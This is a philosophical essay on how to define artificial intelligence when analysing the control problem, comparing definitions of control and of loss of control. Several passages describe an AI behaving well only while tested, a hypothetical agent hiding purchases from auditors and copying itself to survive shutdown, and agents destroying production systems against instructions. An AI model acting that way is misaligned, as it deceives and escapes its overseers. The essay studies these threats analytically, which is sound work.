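# Defining artificial intelligence for a philosophical analysis of the control problem

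## The control problem and why its analysis needs a definition of AI

The control problem is the question of how people can keep control of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or of outcomes they care about, as those systems grow more capable. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on it since the early 1950s, and much of their disagreement depends on which machines they have in mind. For example, the claim "AI cannot be controlled" is trivially false if AI includes email spam filters, since the account's owner can switch the filter off. If AI means superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, the claim is a serious thesis that can't be refuted just by showing that the system has an off switch.

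Anyone who analyses the control problem needs a working definition of AI. A working definition fixes how a familiar word is used in one inquiry and is not meant to report all its uses. The definition of AI determines which systems the analysis covers.

### From spam filters to agents

Programmers have built spam filters in nearly every style, so the filter is a convenient example for introducing the technical vocabulary. An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to follow step by step. Long division is an algorithm, and every computer program carries out at least one, so the word alone does not distinguish AI from other software.

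The simplest spam filter follows rules written by a programmer, such as one that sends a message to the junk folder if it comes from an unknown address and contains "lottery winner". In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) said that in most computing of the day, a mathematician planned the whole procedure in advance and was happier the less doubt there was about what would happen. Turing thought that a thinking machine would instead have to come about through something closer to teaching.

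Machine learning is the modern form of that idea. Instead of writing the rule, the programmer collects thousands of messages that people have labeled as spam or not spam, and a training procedure adjusts numbers inside the program until its classifications match those labels. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained the difference with programs that play checkers. The crudest kind scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as captured pieces and mobility, and a human opponent finds its play rigid. A learning program periodically stops, works out which weights would have fitted its won games better than its lost ones, and continues with the new weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours, these programs could clearly outplay the people who had written them.

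A neural network is one kind of program that machine learning produces. It consists of many simple arithmetic units connected by numbers that training adjusts. An engineer can print out every one of these numbers and still be unable to explain why the network sent a particular message to junk. *A new control problem?*, by the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022), gives this opacity as one reason people may find it hard to keep complete control over some forms of AI.

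A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions, translate, write computer code and, if someone asks in plain English, sort spam. An AI agent takes in information about its surroundings and acts on those surroundings to pursue a goal. Current AI agents are mostly language models connected to tools such as a web browser or an email account. An agent told to keep an inbox in order might delete messages, cancel subscriptions and send replies without anyone approving each step.

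Writing on the control problem uses the word "agent" in two senses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that in AI the word does not imply acting on anyone's behalf and can apply to corporations, nations and thermostats. In economics, an agent is someone whom another party, the principal, appoints to act in its interest.

### Four statements of the problem and the machine behind each

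Besides *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing gave a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme, under the title *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951). Once machine thinking had started, he expected it to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the wording that Nyholm quotes. (Russell's short paper credits the line to the other talk, which does not contain it.)

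The machine in this picture thinks in a general way and better than people, but no such machine existed at the time. Turing held that a digital computer with the right program could imitate a brain, but he conceded that nobody knew how to write the program and that it would probably need a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he suggested that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though humans as a species would still feel greatly humbled.

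Wiener was writing about machines that already existed, or nearly did. A machine does not have to be cleverer than people to pose his version of the problem. It can outdo them at a task through speed and precision alone, and they may understand what it was doing only after it has finished. Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine is running, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they want and not just something that resembles it. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory's controller need not have learned anything, so Wiener's problem also applies to ordinary software that people would not normally call AI. He also imagined a learning machine,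 trained on war games, that decides when to push the button in a missile war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points at the cost of national survival.

*Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), considers a much narrower range of machines and defines the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". Bostrom explains it in terms from economics. The sponsor of an AI project has to worry that the developers will not act in the sponsor's interest, a familiar problem with established remedies such as background checks and outside auditors. The project also has to worry that the finished system will harm its interests, a problem Bostrom calls unprecedented. With other technologies, engineers can test in the laboratory, release the product gradually and stop if trouble appears.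 A superintelligence capable of strategic planning could behave well for as long as the tests lasted, so good test results would be little evidence that it was safe.

That reasoning depends heavily on how capable the system is. If it cannot plan strategically, the usual tests work again. Bostrom remarks that if engineers limit a system too severely, it is "just another piece of dumb software". Such a system is safe but does not solve the control problem, because somebody else could still build a dangerous one.

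Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, describes the problem as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". He compares humanity's position with that of the gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human lineage and who now have no future beyond what humans allow them (quoted in the Cato Institute's review, *Human Compatible*). Although this comparison suggests a machine like Bostrom's, Russell's first illustration is the software that selects posts for people on social media, which he describes as not particularly intelligent. Its designers set it to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that it does so partly by changing users' preferences until the users are easier to predict. The extent of the resulting harm is less certain than the book suggests. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, whereas Russell's later paper says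 only that the effect is possibly contributing to polarization.

Russell defines machines as intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees. A badly stated objective does some damage when the machine pursuing it is less intelligent and a great deal when it is highly intelligent. The click-maximiser and the superintelligence are therefore both part of the control problem for Russell, whereas Bostrom excludes the click-maximiser.

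*Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom by the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), suggests that the definition of AI matters a lot even if all four were worried about roughly the same thing. Agar grants that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of wiping out humanity, but he denies that progress in AI is likely to produce such a system. People have always treated computers as tools and supplied the agency themselves, and where machines do acquire agency, he expects it to arrive in small steps that leave humans well protected. He gives the example of Watson, the IBM system that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not make a plan to go there. The example is dated, since an AI agent with a browser and a payment card could now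 book the trip, although Agar might answer that the steps in between were small. He and Bostrom disagree mainly about which machines people will have to control, rather than about what a superintelligence could do.

Evidence about one of these machines also applies poorly to the others. Millions of people have switched off spam filters without incident, but that is almost no evidence about a system that can plan around the switch. Equally, Bostrom's argument that a system might behave well for strategic reasons is no reason to distrust a laboratory test of a bottle-factory controller. An author who uses one word for all these machines can apply evidence from one case to another without noticing.

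### Kinds of definition

Turing (1950) refused to define his terms by common usage, which is what looking "AI" up in a dictionary would amount to. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he asked whether machines can think, and pointed out that if common usage fixed the meaning of "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could answer the question. He thought this absurd and instead asked, in effect, whether a machine could pass for a human in a typed conversation.

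A dictionary definition tells readers enough to understand a word's ordinary use. It does not have to draw a sharp line, and ordinary use of "AI" does not supply one. Longer reference works may not help either, because "AI" also names a field of research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines it as the field devoted to building artificial animals and, for many, artificial persons. The control problem concerns the things the field builds, and a definition of the field does not settle which of them count as AI.

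A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a term without any commitment to match earlier use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) illustrates this with an invented word, "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. An author could likewise stipulate that "AI" means kettles. The stipulation could not be false, but a proof that AI is controllable would then show only that kettles are controllable.

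A working definition falls between the two. It keeps the central uses of the word and settles the unclear ones to suit the inquiry. Skillful Reasoning's *Definitions and Conceptual Analysis* gives the example of youth, which has no exact age at which it ends. A philosopher who asks how the duties of young people differ from those of adults may therefore define "youth" as being under a certain age. David Hitchcock, in a 2020 book on definition, mentions a labour survey whose author has to decide which people without jobs to label "unemployed". A different decision would change the unemployment figure even if nobody gained or lost a job. Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose, and the tests he set for it also apply to definitions of AI.

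A working definition of AI should identify the subject of the analysis without settling the control problem. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, argues that good definitions in philosophy come out of long debate and cannot serve as its starting point. He objects to settling hard questions by definition, as when students say that whether a failure to act can be a cause all depends on how one defines "cause". But he accepts an instructor explaining at the outset what "negative event" means, because that only identifies the subject. A definition of AI that included "beyond human control" would assume an answer to the question under analysis. Swartz also warns that authors who narrow a familiar word often slip back into its ordinary meaning within a few pages, which is a risk with a word as familiar as "AI".

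### What a word means and what it applies to

A definition gives a word a meaning, which philosophers call its intension, and determines the set of things the word applies to, called its extension. "George Washington" and "the first President of the United States" refer to the same man but have different meanings. Scope depends on extension, so two authors can word their definitions quite differently and still analyse the same systems. Other authors use the same term, "AI", for sets of machines that barely overlap.

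Much of the control problem concerns machines that do not exist yet, so a definition of AI for this subject has to cover possible machines as well as actual ones, at least those that the author's argument mentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes definitions with no actual counterexamples from definitions with no possible ones. For example, "software produced by machine learning" might fit every system that worries people today but miss a dangerous system that somebody builds by another method in ten years.

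A counterexample can show that a definition is over-inclusive, meaning it covers systems irrelevant to its purpose, or under-inclusive, meaning it leaves out relevant ones. The same definition can therefore suit one purpose and fail another. Defining AI as superintelligence suits Bostrom's question but is badly under-inclusive for someone studying social media, because it excludes all the systems they study. Russell's broad notion of an agent suits a textbook that uses one framework for everything from thermostats upward. It is over-inclusive for an argument about machines seizing power, since a thermostat is a counterexample to any claim that all such agents are dangerous.

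A single definition can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Nyholm describes a definition in Turing's spirit, on which AI exists once a machine can successfully imitate a thinking human. For Wiener's purposes, this includes a harmless program that chats convincingly and excludes the war-game machine, which never has to talk to anybody. Over-inclusion tends to make sound general claims look false, because some trivial gadget is always an exception. Under-inclusion makes a claim look better supported than it is, and is harder to spot because the definition has already excluded the awkward cases.

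Choosing a working definition therefore involves several decisions, and their order matters. The first is what control means. It could mean being able to stop a system, understanding it or getting the results one wants, and the choice affects which systems pose a problem. The author then needs standards for a good definition, and must decide whether the analysis needs the word "AI" or could just name the systems it is about. Only then is it worth comparing existing definitions. After comparing them, the author must decide how to separate AI from ordinary software and whether to include only systems that pursue goals. The author must also decide whether the definition applies to a trained model, the system built around it or a whole group of systems, and how capable it has to be. Finally, the author must check that the argument uses the same definition from premises to conclusion, and test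 that definition and its rivals on the same list of systems, since a definition that seems sound in the abstract can still misclassify a simple device such as a thermostat.

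## Deciding what control means before defining AI

A neural-network spam filter is easy to switch off but hard to understand. Under the same definition of AI, it poses no control problem if control means being able to stop a machine, but it already poses one if control requires understanding the machine. In that second sense, so does nearly every other neural network in use. An author who defines AI before deciding what control means may therefore end up with a definition that includes many systems that pose no control problem in the chosen sense and omits others that do.

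### Degrees and dimensions of control

Nyholm treats control as a matter of degree. It can be more or less direct. A driver who turns the steering wheel controls a car more directly than a passenger who has to ask a chauffeur. Similarly, people can raise an arm at will, but they can lift a bad mood only indirectly, for example by playing jazz or going for a run. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in heavy rain or when tired, while a poor one may manage only on a dry road after a good night's sleep. Engineers, too, may control an AI system well in the laboratory but much less well once it is operating outside it.

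Nyholm also lists five dimensions of control:

- whether the thing tracks the controller's values, wishes or instructions
- how well the controller understands it
- whether the controller can monitor it
- whether the controller can intervene, and how precisely, often and easily
- whether the controller can change, update or stop it

Someone who had all five dimensions of control in full, across a wide range of circumstances, would have maximum control. Nyholm thinks this is unusual, because people tend to have each dimension only in part, and the dimensions tend to be divided among several people. For instance, a vendor might be able to update a hospital's diagnostic system and a doctor might be able to overrule it, while nobody fully understands it.

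Which machines raise a control problem depends on which dimension of control an author requires. If control means understanding the machine, the problem covers neural networks of every size, including harmless ones, but not Wiener's bottle factory, whose controller can be simple enough for any engineer to read. If control means being able to stop the machine, the problem excludes the bottle factory and most neural networks, and covers mainly systems that could resist a shutdown or do their damage before anyone could turn them off. The first dimension is harder to apply because it combines things that can conflict, as when the bottle factory followed its owner's instructions perfectly but produced a result he did not want.

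### Four ways to stop a car

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) uses an example to separate instructions from wishes. A passenger in a self-driving car says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has calculated that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

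These kinds of control require different kinds of machine. Explicit control needs only a mechanism that responds to a command, which any lift has. Aligned control needs a model of the person giving the command, so it makes little sense to ask whether a lift is under aligned control. Yampolskiy describes delegated control as belonging to a superintelligent system that knows better than its passengers what is good for them. An author who uses "control" to mean aligned control has therefore excluded most simple machines before defining AI.

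Yampolskiy concludes that no option offers both control and safety. People who keep control can give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the machine decides everything, people aren't in control. This conclusion seems too quick, because implicit and aligned control lie between those extremes, and most passengers would choose them. He would probably answer that aligned control depends on the machine guessing correctly, and he holds that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety".

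That standard suits only very powerful machines, and Yampolskiy restricts the control problem to them when he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He recognises other versions of the problem, for narrow AI (built for a limited range of tasks) and for artificial general intelligence, and he grants that a program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. He then analyses only the hardest version, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, arguing that a solution to it would also solve the easier ones. That argument doesn't justify his choice, because his result is negative rather than a solution. A proof that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence would not show whether people can control a self-driving car.

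### Control as setting and getting goals

Both accounts so far describe control over a machine. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start instead with what people want. They point out that a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry even after a great harvest. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody is in control of travelling faster than light, because it is impossible. Buying a ticket doesn't put anyone in control of winning the lottery, because a win would be luck. Humanity isn't in control of the sunrise either, because it happens whatever people do.

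Whoever sets the goal is an "entity", and whatever the entity uses to achieve it is a "system". If staff want their office kept within two degrees of 20°C, they are the entity, and the thermostat and heater are the system. A company or a research community can also be an entity. The roles can overlap. For example, a truck driver is part of a delivery company's system and also an entity with their own goals. Chin and colleagues allow that a sufficiently autonomous AI agent may count as an entity too, whether or not it is conscious.

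An entity has to meet four conditions to be in control. It must be able to set and re-set goals, as the staff do when they turn the heating down for the weekend. Its system needs a working control loop, in which it senses the surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes and then senses again. The system also needs "requisite variety", the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to cope with whatever happens in the surroundings. A heating system lacks it if the heater is too weak for a blizzard or the thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. Finally, the system needs goal alignment, which means that its parts don't work against one another or against the whole. A company fails this condition when one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output.

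Chin and colleagues also express the idea as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s*. Its value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can achieve it reliably. An entity is in control of a particular goal *g* if some system available to it makes *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It is in control without qualification if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for every goal and system it chooses. A yes means a good chance of success, not a guarantee. An entity can therefore lose control of a minor goal and keep control of a major one. If the iceberg had opened only four of the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments instead of five, the ship could probably still have reached New York.

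If this is what control means, people lose it all the time, as when they miss a train or a government loses an election. People can also lose it to AI far below superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues argue that this has been possible for a long time. In one of their examples, an AI agent deleted and rebuilt a software environment at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. They also cite a study in which doctors who had used AI continuously during colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths. Academic journals and courts face a different problem, because AI can produce weak papers and fake evidence faster than people can check them. The journals are probably the best support for the claim that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it, since editors have lost some control over them and no machine has taken it.

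Chin and colleagues adopt a definition of AI only after working all this out. They choose a broad one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), partly because it refers to inputs, outputs and objectives, which matches the notion of a system in their account of control.

### Control over a machine and control over outcomes

Chin and colleagues complain that writers often assume that losing control of an AI means losing the things people care about, without explaining why. Either loss can happen without the other. A delivery company doesn't steer its trucks, but it gets its parcels delivered. Conversely, a government might have a working off switch for the software that runs its hospitals but be unable to use it because patients would die.

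A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post for a user, shows why the definition of control matters. The first sense is control over the machine. The company that runs the recommender can monitor it, change what it optimises and shut it down the same day. Its engineers may not understand every recommendation, so they lack part of one of Nyholm's dimensions of control, but few people would say they had lost control of it.

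Control can also mean control over outcomes. A user who wants to vote for the candidate who would best serve her interests can set that goal, but the recommender filters much of what she learns about the candidates, which interferes with the sensing part of her control loop. It may also gradually change which goals she sets. Chin and colleagues count both as ways of losing control. How far this happens is uncertain, as Russell's differing statements about polarization suggest, but on this reading the recommender at least belongs in the analysis. Meanwhile, the company may be in full control of its own goal, which is to keep her watching, so asking whether "we" have lost control of the recommender hides the difference between her position and the company's.

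The result is different for an autonomous general agent that can plan for months, do almost any work that people do on computers and copy itself to new servers. Suppose a research institute tells such an agent to obtain as much computing capacity as possible. The agent hides purchases from the auditors and starts copies of itself elsewhere, which would keep running if the institute switched off the original. The institute can no longer monitor or stop the agent, so it has lost control over the machine. It has also lost control over outcomes, because it can't spend the same money on anything else.

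The case is less clear if nobody can stop the agent but it delivers exactly what the institute wanted. The institute has still lost control over the machine, though it might seem to control the outcomes. But if it decides next year that it would rather have laboratories than computers, it cannot redirect the agent. It therefore fails Chin and colleagues' first condition, which requires the ability to re-set goals. The passenger in Yampolskiy's example of delegated control lacks control for a similar reason, because he may enjoy the gym but did not choose to go there.

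The agent therefore belongs in the analysis on either reading of control, whereas the recommender belongs only if control means control over outcomes. An author concerned with control over machines can require a good deal of autonomy in the definition of AI and lose few relevant cases, but an author concerned with outcomes can't. It is also not obvious why an analysis concerned with outcomes should be limited to AI. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms fell into a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. Chin and colleagues use it as an example even though, as they note, the algorithms were not AI.

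### Humanlike robots and the wrong kind of control

Nyholm questions whether more control is always better than less. His "new control problem" is the question of when complete control over robots and AI is unambiguously good. His main example is the Tesla Bot, a humanoid robot that Elon Musk presented in 2021. Musk promised that it would be friendly, weak enough for a person to overpower and slow enough to run away from. That is reassuring to anyone worried about losing control. But Nyholm asks readers to imagine that it looked and behaved like Erica, a lifelike robot woman built by the Japanese researcher Hiroshi Ishiguro. Wanting complete control over such a machine could symbolise wanting complete control over a person, which is wrong.

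Nyholm objects to what control over a humanlike robot represents. He doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, so he does not claim that control would wrong the robot itself. His objection creates a dilemma, because leaving the robot uncontrolled might be unsafe. He advises against building humanlike robots unless there is a strong reason to, as there may be with Kaspar, a robot used in experimental therapy for autistic children. He has no such objection to controlling AI that people use as an extension of their own agency. He compares that kind of control with self-control, which many philosophers consider good in itself.

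Capability has almost no bearing on whether a system raises Nyholm's problem. A robot with Erica's face and software no more capable than a spam filter would be a central case, while a superintelligence in a data centre, with no body and no human manner, would probably not be a case. A definition of AI that ranks systems by capability would put the superintelligence first, even though the robot is the clearer case of the problem.

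In a reply that Chin and colleagues also discuss, Vacek (2023) recommends limited but considerable control over AI instead of complete control, which is practically impossible with an advanced system and would defeat the purpose of having a system that works things out for itself. Vacek also denies that controlling another person is wrong by default. Parents, teachers, employers and the leaders of research teams all exercise considerable control, and they would be failing in their roles if they didn't. Their authority has limits, though. An employer may check an employee's work but not interfere with her religion. Vacek leaves open whether control over a humanlike robot is more like a reasonable employer's or a jealous partner's.

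This weakens Nyholm's argument, since control is not wrong merely because it resembles control over a person. But the comparison with employment is imperfect, because employees can usually resign and a robot that merely looks like a person has not agreed to anything. The disagreement matters little for defining AI, because even if Vacek is right, the machines in question are still the ones that look or act like people.

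### What counts as loss of control

People who write policy usually start by defining "loss of control" rather than control, and their definitions differ widely. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date". According to the paper, even a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails technically counts as loss of control.

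The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term much more narrowly. It requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". According to the report, this would require systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The report expressly sets aside present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended ways. It focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and leaves passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily, mostly to a separate discussion of human autonomy.

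*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both active and passive loss of control. A government's over-reliance on AI could therefore count as loss of control in this document but fall outside the main discussion in the other, although both were published in the same year and use similar wording.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader in another respect. It covers risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct" a model, change it or turn it off, even if control is easy to regain. In their Apollo Research report *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared this wording with the previous edition of the International AI Safety Report, which required "no clear path to regaining control". Their example was an AI coding system that wiped a company's production database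 after being told not to change anything. The incident fits the European wording because the company had failed to direct the system reliably, but it doesn't fit the Safety Report's because regaining control was simple.

The drafters of the European code may have had more dramatic cases in mind. Its full text, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also mentions deception, self-replication and power-seeking as possible sources of the risk. But people can easily fail to "reliably direct" a system, and a wiped database fits the code's wording even if no power-seeking was involved.

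A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the United States in 2025 defines loss of control even more broadly, to include an AI system deviating from rules set by its designers or operators. Read literally, this would cover the Air Canada chatbot that, as Chin and colleagues mention, offered a discount against company policy. The bill's list ends with a phrase about harm to humanity, which may or may not apply to the earlier items. If it does, the chatbot would probably not count as a loss of control.

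Stix and colleagues propose keeping the broad term and dividing it into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They drew the line between deviation and the more serious degrees at about $1.4 billion. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so none of them was a deviation. Most of this literature is apparently not about the minor incidents that the European wording includes, although writers may also be less likely to describe minor incidents in detail.

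The three degrees combine two measures, how bad the event is and how hard it is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so their chart can't show an event that is high on one measure and low on the other. Such an event is possible in principle. A general-purpose agent that copied itself across the internet and then did nothing of consequence would be impossible to recall but nearly harmless. The Safety Report's 2026 wording seems to include this case, yet *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it reads the definition as limited to catastrophic and existential risks. It would be safer to state that limit separately, as the 2025 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety does by mentioning such risks in its definition.

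Because the Safety Report's definition uses the word "anyone", it does not count the theft of an AI system as a loss of control if the criminals direct the system successfully. The developer would call this a loss of control, and Yampolskiy sides with the developer. He writes that if a random user can control your AI, you are not controlling it.

Several of these definitions also partly settle what counts as AI, because they cover only certain kinds of system. The Safety Report's definition applies to general-purpose systems, and the Singapore Consensus's to advanced ones. A recommender system that only ranks videos is not general-purpose, so even if it misled every voter in a country and there were no practical way to undo the damage, this would not be a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition.

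## Criteria for a working definition, and whether the word AI is needed

An author who has decided what control means will usually still have to choose among several definitions of AI. Carnap had the same difficulty with the word "probability", which scholars of his day defined in many incompatible ways. In 1950, before defending his own definition, he set out four criteria for a good one: similarity to the existing use of the word, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

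### Carnap's four criteria

A new concept is similar enough if people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the counterexample of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with what people mean by the word. Exactness requires rules of use clear enough to connect the concept with others in a scientific system. It often grows in stages, as when scientists moved from "warm" to "warmer than" and then to a temperature in degrees. A fruitful concept is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements" (quoted in *Working Definition*, A General Theory of Intelligence). Simplicity matters least, and Carnap asked only that a concept be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

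One of Carnap's examples was the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them. The new concept is less similar to the old one, but zoologists can make more general statements about the animals it covers.

*Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, explains that all four criteria are matters of degree and that no explication is the single correct one. Two authors with different purposes can explicate the same word differently without either being wrong, but they first have to say which use of the word they want to make precise. For example, the logician Alfred Tarski gave an exact account of "true" as used in "true sentence", which doesn't apply to "true friend".

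Carnap found that people arguing about probability often had different things in mind. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, while others meant how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept could cover both. Arguments about AI may be partly like this. If Wiener's bottle factory and Bostrom's superintelligence turn out to be separate subjects, an author would do better to define each than to look for one definition that fits both.

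The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a vague concept with an exact one only serves "to change the subject" and does not solve the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a clearer problem may replace the original one. For the control problem, Strawson seems at least partly right. People who fear losing control of AI worry about certain machines, and a proof about a technically defined class of programs won't reassure them if those machines fall outside it. That is a good reason to take similarity seriously, even though Carnap was willing to relax it.

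### Wang's application to AI

The computer scientist Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applies the four criteria to intelligence. To meet the similarity criterion, a definition has to count ordinary humans as intelligent, because the concept began with people. It also has to allow for non-human intelligence, or AI would be impossible by definition. And it has to exclude some systems, since most people do not call a program that sorts a list intelligent. Wang disregards advertisers' use of "intelligent" to mean "better".

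An exact definition of intelligence cannot rely on words such as "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", which are no clearer than "intelligence" itself. Some definitions look more exact than they are. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that defining artificial general intelligence as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and under what conditions. Using mathematics does not fully solve this problem. Wang notes that the axioms of probability are exact, but people still disagree about how to apply them.

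Wang's version of fruitfulness suits somebody who wants to build AI. A fruitful definition helps researchers choose which features of the human mind to reproduce. He uses his own, which centres on adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, to guide the design of a reasoning system. Someone analysing the control problem has a different purpose, and doesn't need to know how to build a machine to ask whether people could stop it.

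Wang admits that the criteria conflict and that researchers weight them subjectively. He compares the final choice to a weighted sum of scores. Subjective weights still rule out some definitions, because a definition that scores worse than a rival on all four criteria gets a lower total under any set of weights.

### What carries over from law

Lawmakers need definitions that courts can enforce. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) derives six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law. A definition must be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It must be precise enough for people to know whether a rule applies to them, and ordinary people should in principle be able to understand it. It should also be practicable, so that officials can decide cases with little effort using the information they normally have, and flexible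 enough to accommodate technical progress.

The requirements on inclusiveness apply unchanged in philosophy. Schuett gives an example of an under-inclusive definition. If AI must be able to achieve its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians is not AI, although it is the kind of system a regulator should worry about. The definition would be just as unsuitable for an analysis of control, because incompetent machines can also be hard to control.

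Flexibility matters even more in philosophy than in law, because a philosopher's argument has to cover future machines from the start, whereas a parliament can amend a statute when the technology changes. Precision matters somewhat less, because a philosopher's definition has no legal consequences. A few unclear cases do no harm as long as the argument doesn't depend on them. Understandability largely repeats Carnap's demand for similarity.

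The criterion of practicability mostly doesn't apply to a philosophical definition. Schuett objects to the Turing test as a legal definition partly because courts could not run it every time they had to decide whether something was AI. A philosopher can suppose that an imagined machine would pass and reason from there. Still, a conclusion about "AI" is of little use to anyone who cannot find out which real systems it applies to.

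### A sharp line that departs from ordinary use

The definition of AI as software produced by machine learning is simple and fairly exact, since engineers usually know whether they wrote a program's rules or trained it on data. But it is both narrower and broader than ordinary use. It excludes theorem provers, expert systems and chess programs that search through moves using hand-written rules, all of which researchers have long called AI. Read literally, it also includes a spreadsheet function that fits a straight line to house prices.

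The author could restore similarity by defining AI as software that does things people normally consider intelligent. This would include the chess program again and probably exclude the straight line, but the definition would no longer be exact. Its boundary would also move over time, so whether the chess program counted as AI would depend on the decade. Schuett quotes John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as saying "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

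The whale example suggests that departing from ordinary use is worthwhile if the new group supports more general statements than the old one. By that standard, the machine-learning definition does reasonably well if control means understanding the machine, since most opaque programs are trained, but badly if control means getting the outcomes people want, because it leaves out hand-written software such as a bottle-factory controller.

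### Fruitfulness for the control problem

A definition of AI is fruitful for analysing the control problem if the systems it groups together raise the same control questions. A finding about one system is then at least some evidence about the others, which makes general statements possible.

An author can test a definition by checking whether a claim that the analysis is meant to support holds for different systems the definition covers. Bostrom's warning that test results are poor evidence of safety, for instance, holds for strategic planners but not for spam filters. If the definition covers both, the author can conclude only that the warning holds for some AI, which is too weak to be of much use.

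On this criterion, the best group is the widest one in which every system raises the same questions, even if the answers differ. Two agents might both raise the question of whether their owners can shut them down, although only one of the owners can. The group should not be as uniform as possible, because a group with one member is perfectly uniform but supports no generalisation.

This is circular to some extent, because an author cannot fully know which systems raise the same questions before analysing them. Zoologists were in the same position with whales, and they could start from a rough grouping and correct it as they learned more. An author can likewise start with a provisional definition of AI and correct it, provided the author does not simply remove every system that turns out to be a counterexample to the thesis.

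### Neutrality

A definition could satisfy all of Carnap's criteria fairly well and still guarantee the author's conclusion. An analysis of the control problem therefore also needs a definition that does not by itself imply that people can or cannot control AI.

A simple test of a definition is to describe two systems that meet it, one under human control and one not. If either description is contradictory, the definition already settles whether such systems can be controlled. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence passes because it doesn't rule out control, and Bostrom discusses possible ways of achieving it.

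Part of the definition of AI that Schuett quotes from an American statute does less well. It covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". If this were the whole definition, a system would stop being AI as soon as it came under significant human oversight. The statute avoids this result only because systems can also qualify in other ways, such as by learning from experience.

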